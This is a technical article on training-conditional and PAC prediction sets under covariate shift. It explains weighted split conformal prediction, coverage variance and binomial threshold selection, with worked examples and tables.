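# Training-conditional and PAC prediction sets under covariate shift

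## Background: prediction sets, shifted inputs and two kinds of guarantee

A prediction set is a set of answers that a statistical procedure returns for an input instead of a single best guess. The set is meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability. For example, an ordinary image classifier would return the label "brain" for a photograph, while a set-valued one may return {brain, sea turtle}. The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is about that photograph. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) mention two uses in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*. A robot can avoid any region whose prediction set includes an obstacle, and a medical system can notify a doctor when the set includes a problematic diagnosis.

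Building such sets starts with a trained model and a score s(x, y), a fixed measure of how badly label y fits input x. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the score can be one minus the label's probability. If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for brain, 0.20 for sea turtle and 0.04 for jellyfish, the scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.96. For a threshold τ, the prediction set contains every label y with s(x, y) ≤ τ. The photograph's set is {brain, sea turtle} at τ = 0.85 and only {brain} at τ = 0.75. Raising τ makes the sets larger, so they miss the true label less often.

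To choose τ, the user needs m labelled examples that were not used in training, because a model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones. These examples form the calibration sample, and the user computes the score of each one's true label. Let α be the tolerated miscoverage, the acceptable probability that the set misses the true label. If α is 5%, the simplest rule puts τ near the 95th percentile of the m scores. With a small correction for finite m, this is split conformal prediction. The method works even with a poor model, but the sets are then large. The set of all labels never misses but is useless, so the user wants the smallest sets that meet the guarantee.

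All this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested how coverage changes when they don't, using NASA measurements of airfoil noise, a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the test points came from the same distribution as the calibration points. It fell to 82.2% when the test points were resampled to make certain inputs more frequent.

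### Covariate shift and the likelihood ratio

Call the distribution of the labelled calibration data the source, P, and the distribution of the data in deployment the target, Q. Under covariate shift the inputs have different distributions, P_X and Q_X, while the label given the input has the same distribution in both. The user has labels from the source only. What connects the two is the likelihood ratio

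w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X (x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of x under source and target (for discrete inputs, the probabilities). An input with w(x) = 3 turns up three times as often in deployment as in calibration. Many authors call w the importance weight.

Now take any quantity h(x, y) and average it over the source, weighted by w. In the discrete case:

E_P[ w(X) h(X, Y) ] = Σ p(x) p(y | x) · q(x)/p(x) · h(x, y)

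= Σ q(x) p(y | x) · h(x, y) = E_Q[ h(X, Y) ].

The p(x) cancels, and p(y | x) is the same for source and target. If h is 1 when the prediction set misses the label and 0 otherwise, the target miscoverage equals the source average of w(x)h. This is why the user can learn about target coverage from labelled source data. Setting h = 1 everywhere shows that w averages one over the source.

Each step of the derivation relies on an assumption. The first is that the distribution of the label given the input, p(y | x), does not change. Suppose a disease becomes more common between calibration and deployment, while sick patients' scans look as they did before. The same ambiguous scan is now more likely to come from a sick patient, so p(y | x) has changed and the identity fails. Statisticians study this situation separately, as label shift. A user who has only unlabelled inputs from the target cannot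 check this assumption from the data and has to argue for it from knowledge of the problem.

The other assumption, called absolute continuity and written Q_X ≪ P_X, is that the target must not contain inputs the source never produces. Where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined, and reweighting the calibration sample cannot make up for examples that are not in it. The source may produce inputs that the target does not contain, so a model calibrated on day and night images can be used on night images alone. The assumption fails if the model is calibrated only on day images and then used at night.

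Park and colleagues test their method on what they call support shift, for instance from ordinary photographs to digitally corrupted ones. For these tests they train the network with unsupervised domain adaptation, a technique for making features learned on one kind of data usable on another, and they note that computing the ratio on such features can make the weights more stable. The covariate-shift assumption then has to hold for the features, which is a separate claim from its holding for the raw images. Their conference poster gives the prediction sets for a photograph of a turtle. The set is {brain}, which misses the true label, when they ignore the shift, and {brain, sea turtle} when they correct for it.

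### Two examples

Example A adapts a case from Park and colleagues in which a self-driving car's model is trained on day and night images but used only at night. Suppose night images make up one tenth of the source population. The target population consists of exactly those night images, so w is 10 for a night image and 0 for a day image.

Example B comes from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026). A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source. The target is a mixture that draws 99% from the source distribution and 1% from the subgroup alone. So w is 0.99 outside the subgroup and 0.99 + 0.01/0.0005 = 20.99 inside it, and the subgroup makes up about 1.05% of the target.

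The largest value of w, taken alone, is a poor guide to how much a shift can reduce coverage. Suppose a threshold misses 5% of source labels. In Example A, all of those misses could fall at night, where each counts ten times, so the target miscoverage could be 50%. In Example B, the worst case is a set that misses the entire subgroup and another 4.95% of the source elsewhere. The target miscoverage is then 20.99 × 0.05% + 0.99 × 4.95%, or about 5.95%. The shift in Example B therefore adds less than one percentage point of miscoverage, compared with 45 in Example A, even though its largest w is about twice as high.

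The calibration data also differ. On average, 10,000 source examples would include about 1,000 night images in Example A but only about five members of the subgroup in Example B.

### Marginal and PAC guarantees

Write D for the calibration sample and C_D for the prediction sets that the user builds from it. Once D is in hand, C_D is fixed, and it has some definite miscoverage on the target:

L_Q(C_D) = the probability that C_D(X) misses Y, for a new pair (X, Y) from Q, with D held fixed.

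One minus this number is the training-conditional coverage. The word "training" is slightly misleading here because it refers to the calibration data, which Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, counts as part of the training set. The coverage varies from one calibration sample to the next, and the user does not observe it. The guarantees in the literature differ in how they account for this variation.

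| Guarantee | Statement | What the probability ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | Pr( Y ∉ C_D(X) ) ≤ α | The calibration sample D from P and the test point (X, Y) from Q, both at once |
| PAC guarantee | Pr( L_Q(C_D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ | Outer probability: D, plus any randomness in the procedure. Inside L_Q: the test point, with D fixed |
| Coverage at each input | Pr( Y ∉ C_D(X), given X = x ) ≤ α for every x | D and the label Y, with the input x fixed |

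PAC stands for probably approximately correct. "Approximately correct" means that miscoverage is at most α, and "probably" means that the user's calibration sample produces such a set with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose α = 5%, δ = 1%, and many hospitals each build prediction sets from their own calibration sample. In the long run, at least 99% of the hospitals get sets that miss at most 5% of their future patients' labels. A marginal guarantee at 5% limits only the miss rate averaged over all the hospitals.

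Marginal coverage bounds the mean of L_Q(C_D) over calibration samples, while the PAC guarantee bounds the probability that L_Q(C_D) exceeds α. A PAC guarantee implies a marginal guarantee at the slightly worse level α + δ, because L_Q(C_D) exceeds α on at most a fraction δ of calibration samples, and it is never more than one. A marginal guarantee does not generally imply a PAC guarantee at similar levels.

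Neither the marginal nor the PAC guarantee specifies how misses are spread over inputs. Vovk gives the example of a set that errs for 10% of men and no women, which can still be valid at 5%. He found a similar imbalance in his spam-filtering data. Over eight random splits, at a nominal error rate of 5%, the sets missed the label for 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of messages with many.

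Vovk shows that coverage at every single x cannot be guaranteed in any useful form if it has to hold for every data distribution and no single input has positive probability of recurring. For a classifier with ten labels and α = 5%, the sets at almost every such input would have to contain at least 9.5 labels on average. In regression, the sets would be infinitely long with probability at least 95%. The proof alters the labels on a region of inputs so small that the sample almost certainly contains nothing from it. Samples from the altered and original distributions are therefore nearly indistinguishable, so the procedure has to allow for nearly any label in that region. The same argument applies around every other input.

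This negative result is why covariate shift is a problem. If a prediction set had miscoverage of at most α at every input, it would have miscoverage of at most α under any input distribution Q_X. In practice, miscoverage varies across inputs, so changing the input distribution can change the overall coverage.

### Origins

The PAC form of the guarantee is older than machine learning. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), Samuel Wilks laid the foundations of the theory of tolerance limits in 1941, in response to a need expressed by Walter Shewhart, the originator of statistical quality control. A manufacturer measures a sample of items and wants two limits that contain, say, at least 95% of all production. Wilks showed that two suitably chosen observations from the sample can serve as the limits, with a stated probability of success,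 for any continuous distribution. With 93 measurements, for example, the interval from the smallest to the largest contains at least 95% of production with a probability of 95%. Classical statistics also had a weaker kind of tolerance region, which contains the required fraction only on average. Vovk points out that the two kinds correspond to training-conditional and marginal validity, respectively.

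Valiant (1984) introduced the two-level structure to computer science in *A Theory of the Learnable*. He called a class of concepts learnable if an efficient algorithm, given random examples, finds with probability at least 1 − 1/h a program that errs on at most a fraction 1/h of cases. He used one parameter h for both bounds for simplicity, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. PAC prediction sets use separate parameters, α and δ, for these two bounds.

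Vovk brought the idea to conformal prediction. He proved that if calibration and test data share a distribution, split conformal sets automatically satisfy a PAC guarantee at a level somewhat worse than the nominal one. A decade later, in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) knew of no comparable finite-sample result for any other distribution-free method.

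Work on shifted inputs began with the marginal guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues replaced the ordinary quantile of the calibration scores with one that weights each score in proportion to its likelihood ratio. In the airfoil experiment, this brought average coverage back up from 82.2% to 90.8%. Methods still often start from their theorem. *KMM-CP* (2026), for example, extends it with kernel mean matching. Park and colleagues instead sought the PAC guarantee under the target distribution and gave the first of the constructions that Pournaderi compares with his own.

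### What the user knows about the ratio

How strong a guarantee the user can get depends on how well they know w. In the first of three cases, they know it exactly. This can happen when the shift is deliberate, as in Example A if the operator restricts the car to night driving and knows that a tenth of the source images are night images.

In the second case the user knows only an interval for w at each input. If night images make up somewhere between 8% and 12.5% of the source, the ratio at night lies between 8 and 12.5. The interval may be certain, or it may be estimated from data and hold only with high probability. If it is estimated, the probability that it fails is added to δ.

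In the third case the user has a single estimate of w, usually fitted to unlabelled inputs from source and target, and no certified bound on its error. This case is the usual one in practice and the hardest to give a guarantee for. The target miscoverage is an average weighted by w, so a procedure that uses the wrong weights controls the miscoverage of a different population, and the user cannot tell from the labelled source data alone how far that population is from the target.

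## Why average coverage can mislead for a single calibration

Two users who calibrate the same model on different samples get different thresholds, and therefore different coverage, even when calibration and test data share a distribution. A short calculation gives the amount of variation in that case and also explains what goes wrong under a shift.

### Coverage when nothing shifts

Suppose the scores are continuous, and write F(t) for the probability that a new score is at most t. A set with threshold t covers the true label exactly when the new score is at most t, so its coverage is F(t).

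Now apply F to each calibration score S_i. The result U_i = F(S_i) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. Split conformal prediction sets τ to the k-th smallest of the m scores, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. Its coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers. That number is at most c exactly when at least k of the m uniforms are at most c, so

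Pr( coverage ≤ c ) = Σ_{j = k}^{m} (m choose j) c^j (1 − c)^(m − j).

This is the Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(m + 1), and the rule for k picks the smallest k that makes this mean at least 1 − α. The formula does not contain F, so the distribution of coverage does not depend on the data distribution or on how good the model is.

For α = 0.1 and m = 1,000, k is 901 and coverage follows Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Coverage falls below 90% for 48% of calibration samples, but the shortfalls are small. It falls below 88.4% for one sample in twenty and below 85% for about one in a million.

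A larger m makes these shortfalls smaller but not rarer. The standard deviation of coverage is roughly √(α(1 − α)/m), so the distribution narrows as m grows but stays centred around 90%. With a million calibration examples, about half of all users would still be below the target, by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### How little an average promises

The Beta distribution is a property of split conformal prediction. The marginal guarantee alone says much less. It bounds the mean of the miscoverage L over calibration samples by α, and Markov's inequality then gives

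Pr( L ≥ t ) ≤ α/t.

With α = 0.1, up to half of all calibration samples could produce sets that miss 20% of labels, and up to a fifth could produce sets that miss 50%. These bounds cannot be improved without further assumptions. A procedure could return empty sets whenever the last recorded digit of the first calibration score is 7, and the set of all labels otherwise. If the ten digits are equally likely, its marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but one user in ten gets sets that never contain the correct label.

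At t = α the bound is 1, so it is uninformative. With α = 10%, for example, miscoverage could be 10.1% on 99% of calibration samples and zero on the rest. The average would be just under 10%, but almost every user would miss the target.

A PAC guarantee, by contrast, keeps marginal miscoverage to at most α + δ, or 6% for α = 5% and δ = 1%.

### Weighted split conformal prediction

The standard way to restore the marginal guarantee under covariate shift is the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues.

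1. Compute the score S_i and the likelihood ratio w(X_i) of every calibration example, and the ratio w(x) of the test input.
2. Add all these ratios together: W = w(X_1) + … + w(X_m) + w(x).
3. Give each calibration score S_i the probability w(X_i)/W. The test input's own share, w(x)/W, goes to a score of infinity.
4. Let τ(x) be the smallest t for which the calibration scores up to t have total probability of at least 1 − α. If even all of them together fall short, τ(x) is infinite.
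5. Return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ τ(x).

If w is one everywhere, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Any constant factor in w cancels in step 3, so the user needs to know the ratio only up to scale.

The threshold now depends on the test input through w(x). In Example B, with α = 5% and a calibration sample whose ratios add up to 1,000, the threshold for an ordinary input is the score at or below which 95.1% of the calibration weight lies. For a member of the over-represented subgroup, with w(x) = 20.99, that figure is 97.0%. If w(x)/W exceeds α, the method returns every label.

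The reason for placing weight at infinity comes out of the proof. Take the m calibration examples and the test example with its true label, and suppose someone shuffles them and hides which is which. Without a shift, each of the m + 1 examples is equally likely to be the test example. With a shift, the joint density when example i came from the target and all the others from the source is

q(x_i) · Π_{j ≠ i} p(x_j) · Π_j p(y_j | x_j) = w(x_i) · Π_j p(x_j) p(y_j | x_j).

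The product on the right is the same for every i, so the probability that example i is the test example is proportional to w(x_i). The test score is therefore a random draw from the m + 1 scores with the probabilities in step 3. It is at most the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of those scores with probability at least 1 − α.

One difficulty remains, which is that the user does not know the test score. But moving a value that already lies above a quantile even higher leaves the quantile where it was. The test score therefore exceeds the quantile of all m + 1 scores exactly when it exceeds the quantile computed with infinity in its place. Averaging over all possible shuffled collections gives

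Pr( Y ∈ C_D(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument for average coverage requires both the calibration examples and the test example to be random, because it treats them as interchangeable up to their weights. It never holds the calibration sample fixed, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for the particular sample a user has.

With continuous scores, ordinary conformal sets have marginal coverage of at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), so they cannot overcover by much on average. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that no comparable upper bound seems possible for weighted sets without conditions on w, because a single calibration score can carry a large share of the total probability.

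### Example A with 1,000 calibration images

In Example A, every test image is a night image, and the ratio is 10 for night images and 0 for day images. The weighted method therefore ignores day images and weights night images equally, which makes it the same as ordinary split conformal prediction on the N night images in the calibration sample. The Beta distribution applies again, with N in place of m.

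With m = 1,000, N averages 100. For N = 100 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest night score, because 0.9 × 101 rounds up to 91. Coverage then follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution.

| Setting (α = 0.1, m = 1,000) | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.95 points | 48% | about 1 in a million |
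| Example A, N = 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 2.96 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| Example A, N = 100, no weight at infinity | Beta(90, 11) | 89.1% | 3.08 points | 58% | 9.9% |

The first two rows have almost the same mean and nearly the same share of samples below 90%, but coverage can fall further below the target under the shift. One calibration sample in twenty gives coverage below 84.8% with the shift, compared with 88.4% without it. N also varies. It lies between 80 and 120 for about 97% of calibration samples, and the standard deviation falls from 3.3 to 2.7 points as N increases over that range.

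The last row describes a common simplification in theoretical work, which leaves out the test input's weight. All test inputs then share one threshold, which is easier to analyse and deploy. That threshold is never higher than the conformal one, so coverage is never higher either, and the exact marginal guarantee no longer holds. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives an example with no shift, ten calibration scores and a 90% target. The simplified rule uses the ninth smallest score as its threshold, which gives average coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. Pournaderi also proves that the difference in coverage becomes negligible relative to the spread of coverage as m grows, provided K² is finite.

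### What determines the spread

Example A is unusually simple because w takes only two values, one of them zero. For a general ratio, Pournaderi derives the variance of the coverage in large samples:

variance ≈ [ α²K² + (1 − 2α) · E_Q( w(X); s(X, Y) > q ) ] / m.

Here q is the threshold that would give target coverage of exactly 1 − α. The last expectation is the average over the target distribution of the ratio w(X), with w(X) replaced by zero when the score is at or below q, so only inputs whose labels an ideal set would miss contribute to it.

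To see where the formula comes from, compare the sample with q. A calibration example that q covers pulls the estimated threshold down, with force αw. An example that q misses pushes it up, with force (1 − α)w. Over the source population these forces balance. In a particular sample they do not, and the imbalance decides whether the threshold lands above or below q. The variance of a single example's contribution is

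α² · E_Q( w; s ≤ q ) + (1 − α)² · E_Q( w; s > q ).

The weights in these terms are averaged over the target because the average of w² over the source equals the average of w over the target. The two expectations add up to K², and substituting this gives the formula above.

The term α²K² depends on the shift but not on where the misses fall, and the factor α² makes it small. The other term is usually larger and depends on which inputs the model predicts badly. At α = 0.1, a missed example contributes (0.9/0.1)² = 81 times as much variance as a covered example with the same ratio. If the missed examples also have high ratios, the two effects multiply. The threshold then depends on a handful of heavily weighted misses, so it can change a great deal depending on whether the sample contains two of them or eight.

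With no shift, the formula gives α(1 − α)/m, in line with the Beta distribution. If the ratio is unrelated to whether the set misses, the formula gives K²α(1 − α)/m, as if the sample were K² times smaller. In Example A, K² is 10 and every target input has ratio 10, so the standard deviation is √(0.9/1,000), or 3.0 percentage points. In large samples, no shift with w ≤ 10 can produce a larger standard deviation.

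Example B, where K² is only 1.2, shows how much the location of the misses matters. With α = 5% and m = 10,000, we compare three models whose ideal sets all miss 5% of the target.

| Where the misses fall in Example B | Standard deviation of coverage | Unshifted sample with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| None in the subgroup | 0.22 points | about 10,000 |
| Equally often inside and outside the subgroup | 0.24 points | about 8,300 |
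| The whole subgroup, and the rest elsewhere | 0.49 points | about 2,000 |

So the same shift can reduce the effective size of the calibration sample by almost nothing or by four fifths. A common rule of thumb for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the ratios, not the scores. In this example it gives about 8,300 in every case.

The effective-sample-size rule can still work well. In their airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues noticed that coverage was more dispersed with weighting under the shift than it had been without a shift. They then ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, with the calibration sample reduced to the effective size, and its coverage histogram closely matched the weighted one. The formula predicts this match when the likelihood ratio and misses are only weakly related.

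The variance formula requires target scores to have a continuous distribution and was first proved for bounded ratios. The later of Pournaderi's two papers shows that a finite K² is enough, and that the usual 1/√m rate does not hold if K² is infinite.

### How often uncorrected sets fall short

Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, compared ordinary conformal sets on unshifted data with weighted sets on artificially shifted data, using four public datasets on wine quality, abalone, concrete strength and power plant output. The coverage target was 80%. The histograms of coverage had heavier tails for the weighted sets.

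This is useful mainly as a qualitative result. The test sets had at most 247 examples, and sampling noise at that size has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points at 80% coverage. That is close to the variation of about 2.7 points that the Beta distribution predicts for 225 unshifted calibration examples. Resampling the test data to create the shift repeated some test examples and dropped others, which probably widened the weighted histograms further.

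The simulations in Pournaderi's paper on sharp bounds avoid most of this noise because he measured the coverage of each set on 300,000 test points. With a 95% target, 2,000 calibration examples and a smooth shift, the weighted quantile's coverage fell below the target for 48% to 53% of 1,000 calibration samples. The share was highest with no shift. As the maximum ratio rose from 1 to 6, the share hardly changed, but the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 percentage point.

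He found similar shares elsewhere:

| Setting | Target coverage | Share of calibration samples that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth shift, simulated | 95% | 48–53% |
| Four public datasets, two strengths of shift each | 90% | 47–53% |
| Ratio equal to 0 or its maximum, as in Example A | 95% | 50–57% |
| Subgroup with 0.1% of the source and 2% of the target | 95% | 52–60% |

All these figures are for the simplified rule, which omits the weight at infinity. Adding that weight can only raise the threshold, so the original method of Tibshirani and colleagues would fail no more often. The omission probably explains some of the excess over 50%. In Example A at N = 100, it raises the failure rate from 45% to 58%. Any method whose coverage is spread fairly symmetrically around the target should fail about half the time.

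In the subgroup simulations, the model's errors were largest inside the subgroup, which is the unfavourable arrangement. The variance was still close to K²α(1 − α)/m, the value when ratios and misses are unrelated. The formula's worst case is possible, but a moderate association between ratio and error did not produce it.

### When the average is enough

Someone responsible for many independent calibrations can reasonably rely on marginal coverage, since they may care only about the total number of misses. Suppose 200 hospitals each calibrate on their own sample, under the conditions of Example A with N = 100, and serve equally many patients. The coverage of a single hospital has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while the average over all 200 has a standard deviation of 0.2 points around 90.1%. A health authority that counts errors across the whole network will therefore see coverage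 close to the marginal level.

Differences in coverage average out across hospitals only if the calibrations are independent. If all 200 hospitals install software that the vendor calibrated once, they share a single draw from the coverage distribution, and adding hospitals does not average out the variation. The same problem arises if one hospital treats most of the patients. Even when the calibrations are independent, a patient at a hospital with 84% coverage does not benefit from another hospital's 95% coverage.

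Frequent recalibration works similarly, but across time instead of hospitals. In the same example, average coverage over a year would vary by about 0.4 points if the team used a fresh sample every week. But labels are often too scarce to collect a new sample that often. A team that keeps its latest 1,000 labels and adds 50 a week needs 20 weeks to replace the whole sample. At most three of its 52 weekly samples do not overlap with one another, so a bad threshold can persist for months.

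The other argument is that sets with the PAC guarantee have to be larger, because the user must raise the threshold to protect against an unlucky sample. In Pournaderi's smooth-shift simulations, the narrowest intervals with a 95% confidence guarantee were 5% to 12% wider than the uncorrected ones. On the public datasets with their original shifts, the narrowest were 7.5% to 51% wider, and a 51% increase makes the intervals much less useful to someone who has to act on them.

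Reliability requires only part of that extra width. In his simulations with rare, heavily weighted inputs, Pournaderi found that the smallest correction that would have kept failures to the permitted share widened the intervals by only 2% to 17%. Users can't apply this correction, because finding it requires knowing the true coverage, but it indicates how much of the extra width comes from proofs that must allow for the worst case.

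The strength of the case for marginal coverage depends mostly on the effective amount of calibration data. With 10,000 examples, no shift and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across calibration sets, and few users would need a stronger guarantee. A shift reduces the effective amount of data, so coverage varies more between calibration sets even though the average does not visibly change. A user with a single calibration set, a large K² and no plan to recalibrate soon has little reason to rely on the marginal guarantee.

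### What experiments should report

Many experiments repeat the calibration on random splits and report the mean coverage, which estimates only marginal coverage. The first two rows of the Example A table would have nearly the same mean in such a report, 90.0% and 90.1%. Yet coverage below 85% is practically impossible in one row and happens to one user in eighteen in the other.

A PAC guarantee requires that the share of calibration samples with coverage below the target be at most δ, so an experiment has to report this share to test the guarantee. It should also report a low percentile of coverage, such as the value that 95% of calibration samples exceed, because the share does not measure how large the shortfalls are. In the smooth-shift simulations, the share stayed near one half while the spread of coverage almost doubled.

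Estimating the share of calibration samples that give coverage below the target takes more data than estimating mean coverage. Each calibration sample needs a large test set, either its own or one shared by all samples. With 250 test examples, a prediction set whose true coverage is 92% will appear to fall below a 90% target about one time in ten and be wrongly counted as a failure. The estimate also needs many calibration samples. If the true share of failures is 5%, an estimate from 100 independent samples has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a method that meets δ = 5% from one that fails 8% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.7 points.

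## Choosing a threshold with an exact binomial bound

Uncorrected sets have coverage below the target level for about half of all calibration samples, because their coverage is centred on that level. To reduce that share to δ, the user has to raise the threshold. When calibration and test data share a distribution, the user can calculate exactly how far to raise it from the binomial distribution. We start with this case because the constructions for shifted data reuse the calculation.

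### Bounding the error rate at one threshold

Suppose the user fixes a threshold t before looking at the calibration sample. A calibration example counts as an error if its score exceeds t, which happens with some unknown probability L(t), the miscoverage at t. The m examples are independent, so the number of errors has a binomial distribution. Write

F(k; m, θ) = Σ_{i = 0}^{k} (m choose i) θ^i (1 − θ)^(m − i)

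for the probability of at most k errors when the error rate is θ. The user observes k and wants an upper bound on the error rate. Clopper and Pearson gave one in 1934:

θ̄(k; m, δ) = the smallest θ for which F(k; m, θ) ≤ δ,

or 1 if every example is an error. In words, it is the lowest error rate at which so few errors would be a rare event, with probability at most δ. The bound can fall below the true error rate only when the observed count is one of those rare low counts, and together these have probability at most δ.

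With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is just under 10% for 84 errors and 10.1% for 85. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), which applies the same bound to a classifier's accuracy at each confidence level, describes the interval as exact. This means that the interval is computed from the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it is valid for any m. The actual failure probability is usually a little below δ because error counts are whole numbers.

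### From the bound to a threshold

The user wants the smallest sets whose Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. The bound rises with the number of errors, so this condition amounts to a limit on the error count:

k(m, α, δ) = the largest k for which F(k; m, α) ≤ δ.

Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, turned this into a short algorithm:

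1. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration example.
2. Find k = k(m, α, δ) by adding up binomial probabilities until the sum would exceed δ.
3. Set τ to the (k + 1)-th largest score, so that at most k examples are errors.
4. If even k = 0 fails the condition, return the set of all labels.

For m = 1,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the sets may miss at most 84 calibration labels, so τ is the 85th largest score. On average over calibration samples, the sets miss 8.5% of labels, which is 1.5 points below α because the stronger guarantee requires a margin.

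Making δ much smaller reduces the number of permitted errors surprisingly little. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the same sample still permits 61 errors. Park, Matni and colleagues also found in their ImageNet tests that the size of the sets depended much more on α than on δ.

### Why searching over thresholds needs no correction

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds with probability 1 − δ for a threshold fixed in advance. The algorithm picks τ after seeing the scores, but δ needs no correction for this, because all the ways to fail are contained in a single event. By contrast, someone who tests 1,000 hypotheses and reports the most favourable one would normally have to divide δ by 1,000.

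Let q be the smallest threshold with miscoverage at most α. It is unknown because it depends on the population, but it does not vary with the calibration sample. Raising a threshold never increases miscoverage, so a threshold has miscoverage above α exactly when it is below q.

Now suppose the algorithm returns some τ < q. At most k calibration scores exceed τ. Every score of q or more exceeds τ, so at most k scores are q or more. But a new score is q or more with probability at least α, since otherwise a threshold below q would already have had miscoverage of at most α. The number of such scores in the sample is therefore binomial with success probability at least α. Since F decreases as the success probability rises,

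Pr( L(τ) > α ) ≤ F(k; m, α) ≤ δ.

This proves the PAC guarantee. If the scores are continuous, the first inequality is an equality, so allowing one more error would break the guarantee. Ties between scores can only lower the probability of exceeding the target error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the matching result for coverage, which follows a Beta distribution when the scores are continuous and is bounded below by that distribution when they are not.

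The argument goes back to Vovk, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a particularly short version. Duchi also shows the alternative of bounding the difference between sample and population error rates at all thresholds simultaneously. General-purpose bounds of this kind can require far more examples. With α = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, a standard learning-theory bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension requires about 271,000 examples to certify even a threshold with zero errors, while the binomial bound requires 1,146. Park, Matni and colleagues could not use the VC bound at these settings on ImageNet, where they had 20,000 calibration examples.

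The proof requires the score to be fixed before calibration. A user who tries ten scores on the same calibration sample and keeps the one with the smallest sets has ten values of q, and so ten events that could cause a failure. Calibrating each score at δ/10 restores the guarantee. With 1,000 examples, α = 10% and δ = 5%, this lowers the permitted count from 84 to 75. The user can instead choose the score on separate data, as Park, Matni and colleagues do when they rescale the network's probabilities. This rescaling noticeably reduced their largest sets.

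### The smallest usable sample

The method returns something other than the set of all labels only if the sample permits k = 0. The probability of no errors at error rate α is (1 − α)^m, so the condition is

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

For small α, this is roughly ln(1/δ)/α.

| α | δ | Smallest m |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 110 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

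Wilks's tolerance interval needed 93 measurements for the guarantee in the second row because it has two ends to estimate from the data, while a prediction set has only an upper limit on the score.

These minimum sample sizes give valid sets that are larger than necessary. With 29 examples, τ is the largest calibration score, and the sets miss only 3.3% of labels on average, although the user would have accepted 10%. A single badly predicted calibration example can also make every future set very large.

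### The same threshold as a raised conformal level

The (k + 1)-th largest of m scores is also the (m − k)-th smallest, which is the threshold that split conformal prediction uses at a nominal level of (m − k)/(m + 1). For m = 1,000 and k = 84, this level is 916/1,001, or 91.5%. A user can therefore get the PAC guarantee at 90% from ordinary conformal software by requesting 91.5%. The inflation γ, the amount added to the nominal level, is 1.5 percentage points in this case.

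Vovk had derived the same binomial condition for conformal sets and proved that it is both necessary and sufficient when scores are continuous. He also noted that it closely resembles the usual way of certifying a classifier on held-out data. Both methods use the same binomial calculation, but in the usual one the user fixes the classifier and counts its errors, while here the user fixes the number of errors and chooses the threshold from the data.

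Simpler formulas for γ are available to a user who is willing to lose some precision. Suppose the nominal miscoverage is α − γ. To fail, the sample must contain at most (α − γ)m scores at or above q, when at least αm are expected. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a shortfall this large, which gives Vovk's result:

Pr( L(τ) > α ) ≤ exp(−2mγ²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives γ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

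Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance an error indicator can have, which is 1/4. The actual variance at an error rate of 10% is only 0.09. Duchi uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. He shows that sets with nominal miscoverage a have true miscoverage of at most a + γ(a) with probability 1 − δ, where

γ(a) = 4 ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( (4 ln(1/δ)/(3m))² + 2a(1 − a) ln(1/δ)/m ).

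The user then chooses the largest a for which a + γ(a) ≤ α. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, the three versions permit the following numbers of calibration errors:

| Calibration examples | Exact binomial | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | none (all labels returned) |
| 1,000 | 84 | 75 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 924 | 877 |

The differences are larger for small α. At α = 1%, Hoeffding's version needs nearly 15,000 examples to return anything smaller than the set of all labels, Bernstein's needs about 800, and the exact one needs 299. Near α = 50%, the variance is close to 1/4 and Bernstein's version loses its advantage over Hoeffding's.

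Without a shift, there is no practical reason to prefer either approximation, since a computer finds the exact count immediately. The exact calculation uses only the number of errors, so it requires every example to count equally. It no longer works when the examples have different weights, but the fixed-quantile argument and inequalities like Hoeffding's and Bernstein's still apply.

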